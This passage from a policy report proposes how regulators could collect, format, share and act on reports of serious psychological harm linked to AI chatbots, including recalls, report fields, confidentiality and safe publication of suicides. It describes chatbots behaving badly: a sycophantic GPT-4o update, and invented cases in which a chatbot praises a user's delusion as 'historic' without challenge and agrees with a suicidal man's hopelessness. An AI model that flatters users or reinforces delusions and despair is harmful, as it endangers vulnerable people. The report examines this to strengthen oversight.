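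Lawmakers often exempt small companies from reporting requirements. The California law in *X Corp.* didn't apply to companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue. Proposed Chinese rules, described by Koh in the Straits Times, would require services that imitate human interaction to send security assessments to the government only if they had more than a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

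Exempting small companies makes less sense for case reports than for audits, because a company with no known serious cases has nothing to report. Small companies may also run some of the riskier products. Bernstein said at the webinar that users who meet safeguards on one platform move to another. If only large operators had to report, cases among users who moved to smaller platforms would go unrecorded. A short form and free help from the regulator would be a better concession to startups than an exemption.

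A duty to report might also lead companies to withdraw services that help people. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that bans would cut young people off from support that is available at any hour. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) prefers parental controls and objects to making chatbots collect more personal data. Both papers concern restrictions on use, whereas a case report wouldn't stop anyone from using a chatbot or require new data from every user.

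A reporting duty could still lead companies to restrict their chatbots in ways that harm users. Erin Mote, who moderated the Brookings webinar, said that a school district in Winterset, Iowa, had banned companion chatbots while working out its existing duty to report abuse and self-harm. Companies might similarly make their chatbots end any conversation that mentions suicide, which could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. They would have less reason to do this if the duty were triggered by a known outcome rather than by the subject of a conversation. The regulator could also ask whether the chatbot had ended the conversation before the harm.

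### What an agency could do with the reports

A regulator that received twenty reports of similar delusions after one model update would need a way to make the company respond. According to Bernstein, no US agency has the power to order a recall of a companion chatbot. She would give that power to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, and would regulate companions by their effect on health rather than their maker's stated purpose. She would also require approval before new products are sold. She regards mandatory reporting as essential to enforcement, because without it an agency can't identify harms before they spread.

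Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary. A manufacturer finds a defect, tells the regulator and fixes it, partly because the regulator could otherwise force it to. Bernstein expects chatbot recalls to work the same way, and chatbots are easier to recall than most products. Carmakers already fix some defects with software updates, and an operator could likewise disable a harmful chatbot feature without the user doing anything. The company could bring the product back once it had made it safe.

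OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was in effect a voluntary recall. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a defect and when it had fixed it. With case reports and recall powers, a regulator could have asked whether anyone had come to harm and whether the restored version was also sycophantic, though less so.

A recall can also hurt users. Bernstein notes that adults in intimate relationships with companions have been very distressed when an update changed the companion's personality. An agency should therefore usually begin with the narrowest fix that works, and have the operator warn users before shutting a companion down. A companion that encourages suicide would justify faster action.

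Her most urgent proposal has little to do with case reports. She argues that bills to keep minors away from companion chatbots, such as the federal GUARD Act, are really recalls, because a company could redesign its product and offer it again. The comparison is strained because a recall normally follows evidence of a defect in a particular product, whereas these bills would remove a whole category in advance. The bills could take effect without any case reports, and they wouldn't protect adults. Her longer-term plan does require reports, because an agency would have to decide which products to recall.

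For the most advanced models, the EU already has a system for reporting serious incidents and acting on them. The AI Office receives the reports, and Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

In the US, reports would have some use even before Congress created a recall power. An attorney general could use them to decide which company to investigate or sue, and a health agency could warn clinicians about a pattern. But both would need staff to read the reports. If nobody did, families would be describing painful experiences to an office that could do nothing about them, and companies could point to their reports as proof that they were being supervised.

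## What should a report contain, and who should see it?

People can use incident reports to learn how a product causes harm or to hold a company responsible for it, but a system that suits one purpose often undermines the other. For example, an engineer who expects a fine is unlikely to explain frankly why a safety filter was off. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, pesticides and healthcare, and concluded that systems with both aims are rare.

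### The main proposals

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system in terms of seven choices. The last column of the table applies their framework to chatbots and is not part of their paper.

| Choice | Options | What might suit serious psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with enforcement kept separate |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Operators, users, relatives and clinicians report to one public body |
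| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | A flaw, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | Harm for required reports, near misses for voluntary ones |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for operators only |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with researchers, plus short public entries |

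The choices affect one another. Anonymity, for example, can encourage people to report but makes follow-up investigations difficult.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining several kinds of AI incident report. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, and the public and journalists could report too. Dixon and Frase wanted one government body to set the minimum contents of every report. As a reason, they pointed to US healthcare, where states had adopted a national list of serious events in different ways, so nobody could combine the results. They also wanted an independent board to investigate the worst cases, as one does for plane crashes.

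Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also favour a mix of mandatory and voluntary reports. But they would extend existing agencies' systems where possible, and start with a few narrowly defined, severe events so that staff aren't overwhelmed. Their examples are safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Psychosis after months of conversation doesn't obviously fit any of these, so a legislature that followed their advice would need to list it explicitly.

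Moore and colleagues, who studied the 19 people's chat logs, want a much wider scope. They want companies to share data through secure repositories on both confirmed harm and "uncertain, borderline events", meaning worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm. They would include the borderline events because these might reveal early warning signs.

Experience in hospitals supports reporting near misses as well as actual harm. Wei and Heim cite a study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so looking only at the worst outcomes would miss most of the chances to learn. However, it is often unclear whether a chatbot user nearly came to harm, whereas a near miss in a hospital is usually a definite event, such as a nurse noticing the wrong dose.

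An operator could have a narrow duty to report each serious harm it knows about, and also add a random sample of borderline conversations, perhaps 1,000 a month, to a wider repository. Researchers could then see how often the same patterns occur in people who stay well, which case reports can't show. Because the people in these conversations would not have reported anything, operators would have to tell users about the sampling and let them refuse.

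Clinicians' proposals tend to start with the patient rather than the company. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the UK's Yellow Card scheme to mental health harm from AI, and *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register that would take reports from health professionals, consumers and relatives. None of these proposals comes with a trial on chatbots. Wei and Heim acknowledge that they didn't weigh the full costs of reporting against its benefits.

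### Designing the form

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) is the closest thing to an international reporting form. It lists 29 fields, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The types of harm include psychological harm.

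In the OECD's reporting framework, the product's name and version and the date are optional, so someone could submit a complete report of a psychosis without identifying the chatbot. The mandatory question about the AI system's role offers answers such as "direct cause" and "contributing factor" but no "suspected" or "unknown", although a reporter can choose "other". A relative filing a report would have to judge the chatbot's role, which trained assessors often disagree about. The OECD lets authorities make more fields mandatory, and they should do so for chatbots. CSET's later list of standard report contents includes technical data and the circumstances of the incident, but it is deliberately general.

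Information is lost when a form omits such details, as the Human Line Project's form for relatives shows. It asks which chatbot the person used but not which version. Morrin and colleagues could establish how long the person had used a chatbot in only 64 of the 185 accounts, and when the harm began in only 86. The tick-box list of harms includes psychosis, addiction, death and divorce, but not self-harm, attempted suicide or mania. Relatives also had to answer "What is your gender?", so it is unclear whether the answer describes the relative or the person affected. These gaps are understandable because the support group didn't design the form for research, but a regulator should avoid them.

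| Field | Why an investigator needs it | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | To tell one faulty update from a general problem | Operator |
| Memory and persona settings | A model may respond differently when it has stored a user's beliefs or is playing a character | Operator, user |
| Length and pattern of use | To see whether long or late-night conversations came before the symptoms | Operator for times, relatives for sleep and work |
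| Event and seriousness | To separate a death or hospital admission from distress that passed | Clinician, relative |
| What the chatbot wrote | To see who first raised an idea and whether the chatbot challenged it | Operator, user |
| Safeguards triggered | To learn whether a crisis referral, break reminder or human review took place, and what followed | Operator |
| Who is reporting | Users and relatives notice different things, and staff may have questions | Reporter |
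| Whether the log still exists | So that someone can stop its deletion | Operator, user |

The form also needs space for earlier illness, medication, drug use and other possible causes of the harm. Almost nobody could complete the whole form alone, so a relative should be able to answer a few plain questions and leave the technical part to the operator.

The operator and the regulator should use the same form. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products, in which 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. Most reports about chatbots will presumably reach the operator first too. With a shared form, a bereaved family would not have to answer the same questions twice.

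A report's record of persona settings should include any text that the user regularly pasted into conversations. One of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations. The account settings alone might have shown nothing unusual.

Dixon and Frase suggest that AI systems could have an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would save technical data about an incident. When an operator receives a report of serious harm, it could save a copy of that user's conversations and memory file, the model version, the hidden instructions it had given the model, and the safety software's scores. The operator would not have to keep every user's conversations permanently, which would be a serious invasion of privacy. It should save the conversations as text, not screenshots,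 because Moore and colleagues had to exclude logs that were difficult to parse, such as image files.

Reporters also need to be able to answer "unknown". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable. If the form forces a relative to choose a start date, the database will present a guess as a fact. A better form would ask whether the reporter saw something happen, heard about it or read it in the log.

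### One case at three levels

The invented 31-year-old accountant who thought he had found a law that predicts the future can show how much detail each reader needs. A confidential report to a regulator might read:

> Case 0417 concerns a 31-year-old male accountant with no psychiatric history. His sister reported the case, and the hospital confirmed his admission. He began using Chatbot K for work on January 12, 2026, and began discussing physics with it at night on March 2. Version 7.4 replaced version 7.3 on March 4. On March 5 the chatbot called his idea "historic", a word he had not used. Memory was on, and he had set no persona. Over the next month his use rose from one hour a day to seven, mostly after midnight. The chatbot never challenged his belief. It showed four reminders to take a break but made no crisis referral; he had not mentioned suicide. He entered hospital on April 2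 with delusions and severe lack of sleep, took an antipsychotic, and recovered within two weeks. Other possible causes are weekend cannabis use or an illness that was starting anyway. The operator has saved the full log and attached 60 messages.

The report doesn't contain his name, but a colleague could easily recognise him from the dates and his job. The regulator needs the dates to check whether other users had similar conversations after the March 4 update. When he stops his medication two months later, returns to the chatbot and relapses, the case number lets staff add this to the same file instead of counting a second case.

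Researchers could work with much less:

> The user was an employed man aged 30–34 with no earlier diagnosis. He developed a grandiose delusion about a scientific discovery while using Chatbot K, which was on version 7.4 at onset, with memory on and no persona. The chatbot first called the idea historically important on day 52 and never challenged it. His daily use rose from one hour to seven between days 49 and 80, mostly at night, and he received four break reminders. He was admitted to hospital on day 80 and had recovered by day 94. He used cannabis and lacked sleep, though it is unknown when the lack of sleep began. A relative reported the case, and the hospital confirmed it. Excerpts are available on application.

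Counting days from first use preserves the order of events without giving the dates. The record must leave out the day the version changed, or anyone could work out the dates from the company's release notes. A researcher who needs the exact words could apply to read excerpts on a secure computer without taking a copy.

The public entry would be shorter still:

> An adult entered hospital with delusions after weeks of heavy use of Chatbot K, version 7.4. A relative reported the case, and the hospital confirmed the admission. Nobody has established whether the chatbot contributed. The regulator has asked the company about similar reports, and the case remains open.

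Readers of this entry would learn that the regulator is looking into version 7.4, but they couldn't judge how convincing the case is. They would have to trust the regulator, which is a good reason to give independent researchers access to the fuller record. If the regulator had only one such report, it could wait and publish several together.

### How much to publish

The best-known confidential scheme is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use to report close calls and mistakes. In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, asked NASA to run it. According to NASA, the FAA reasoned that this would keep reporters anonymous and so "increase the flow of information". NASA has since collected more than 2 million reports. Its analysts remove identifying details before sharing the results with the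 aviation community.

Pilots who have broken a rule also have an incentive to report, because they can avoid a penalty by reporting the incident within 10 days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists other conditions, including that the pilot must not have been found in violation in an FAA enforcement action in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and publishes its findings.

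Confidentiality encourages people to report mistakes they would otherwise hide, but it also prevents the public from using the reports to hold a named airline responsible. For chatbots, such a scheme would best suit employees who notice a failed safeguard before they know of any harm. It would be less suitable for deaths and hospital admissions, which are more like crashes. The aviation scheme is also hard to copy. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined a similar scheme for rail, also run by NASA, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would do better, because the companies compete fiercely and their staff have almost no unions. Unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

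The FDA's databases for drugs and medical devices are open to anyone, so outsiders can check the regulator's work and sometimes find problems first. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a project in which academic researchers investigated adverse drug reactions, found some faster than the FDA had alone, and prompted changes to drug labels. A public database for chatbots would have the usual problem of people mistaking counts for rates, and its written narratives would be far more revealing than those for most drugs. A sensible compromise would be to publish a few standard fields and keep the narratives confidential.

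SaferProducts.gov, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission opened in 2011, lets manufacturers respond to reports about their products. Consumers, doctors and public officials, among others, can report that a consumer product has caused or could cause injury, illness or death. The commission sends a complete report to the manufacturer, normally within five business days, and withholds the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees to share it. It normally publishes the report ten business days later, along with any comment the manufacturer wants to add, but doesn't guarantee that the report is true. The manufacturer can also object that the report contains confidential business information or is materially inaccurate.

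A family can therefore see its report published within weeks, and a company can point out that the person was using a competitor's product. But an unproven allegation may stay beside the company's name for years. Manufacturers sometimes contest publication. In 2012, one sued under a pseudonym, and a federal judge ruled that the report was misleading and blocked its publication.

Giving the operator a right to comment on reports would be riskier for chatbots because the operator has the user's private conversations. OpenAI cited such conversations in its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit. A family can contest an operator's claims about the user in court, but in a public database those claims might stay attached to the entry. The operator's public comment should therefore cover only the product, including the version, the safeguards and any fix. The operator could send anything about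 the user's history to the regulator in confidence.

### Publishing deaths safely

Publicity about a suicide can lead to further suicides, an effect known as suicide contagion. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) combined earlier studies in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* and found that suicides rose by 13% on average in the weeks after media reports of a celebrity's suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%). When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. For general reporting about suicide, they found no clear effect from each additional article.

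These studies observed what happened after the coverage, so other events may explain part of the rise. An entry in a register also reaches far fewer people than news of a film star's death. But journalists will read the register, and the death of a teenager who had used a famous chatbot can attract almost as much attention as a celebrity's. The evidence therefore supports writing entries carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping every death secret.

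WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for media professionals, advises against describing the method or location, reporting the details of suicide notes, using sensational headlines or reducing a death to a single cause. It also recommends telling readers where to find help.

For the invented 41-year-old man, a public entry could state that an adult died by suicide after months of using a named chatbot, that the chatbot had referred him to crisis services and also agreed with his hopelessness, and that the regulator had reached no conclusion about the cause. The entry should link to a crisis service and leave out his name, the place, the method, and his last messages to the chatbot, which might amount to a suicide note.

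A reader in crisis could also look for a chatbot version that a public entry describes as giving dangerous answers. The regulator should leave the user's prompts and any way around the safeguards out of the entry. If the version is still available, the regulator should press the company to fix or withdraw it immediately. It could publish entries about deaths in quarterly batches, so that each one is less likely to become a news story. Urgent warnings about a product could still go out sooner, since they don't have to describe anyone's death.

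### Choosing the recipient

Whoever receives the reports has to understand psychiatric illness and be able to question the company. Few existing bodies can do both.

| Recipient | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Health regulator, such as the FDA or MHRA | Clinical staff and long experience with case reports | Little authority over chatbots that aren't medical devices |
| Consumer protection agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission | Can investigate companies whatever they say their product is for | Little clinical expertise |
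| State attorney general | Can sue, and already has a role in several chatbot laws | Little clinical expertise, and reports would be scattered among states |
| AI office | Understands models and updates | Little clinical expertise, and often a small staff or a narrow remit |
| Independent body | Companies and their staff may trust it more | Somebody has to create and fund it, and it usually can't order changes |

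Some evidence favours sending reports to attorneys general. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The threat of enforcement may have made companies more careful. But a data breach is much easier to recognise than a delusion that a chatbot may have encouraged, and an operator that expects a lawsuit will probably have its lawyers write every report. Having too many recipients would also cause problems. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

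An AI office could test whether a model still behaves as a report describes, but it may not have the staff to read thousands of cases. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. Wei and Heim point out that regulators may not seek out reports that could make them look bad, a problem an independent body would avoid. This worry is weaker for general-purpose chatbots, because health regulators haven't approved them.

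A health regulator therefore seems the best recipient for case reports, if legislators extend its authority to all chatbots for this purpose. They could do this without requiring companies to get approval before releasing a chatbot. The regulator could ask an AI office for technical help. If it suspects a company of breaking the law, it could send its findings, but not users' transcripts, to an attorney general. Until legislators act, a university could run a voluntary register, much as King's College London analysed the Human Line Project's accounts.

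Families shouldn't have to work out which agency is responsible. In the US, the National Response Center accepts reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each one to the right agency. Gailmard and colleagues recommend a similar central intake for AI. The accountant's sister could then report what happened to him without first finding out whether the law treats the chatbot as a medical device, a companion or a consumer product.
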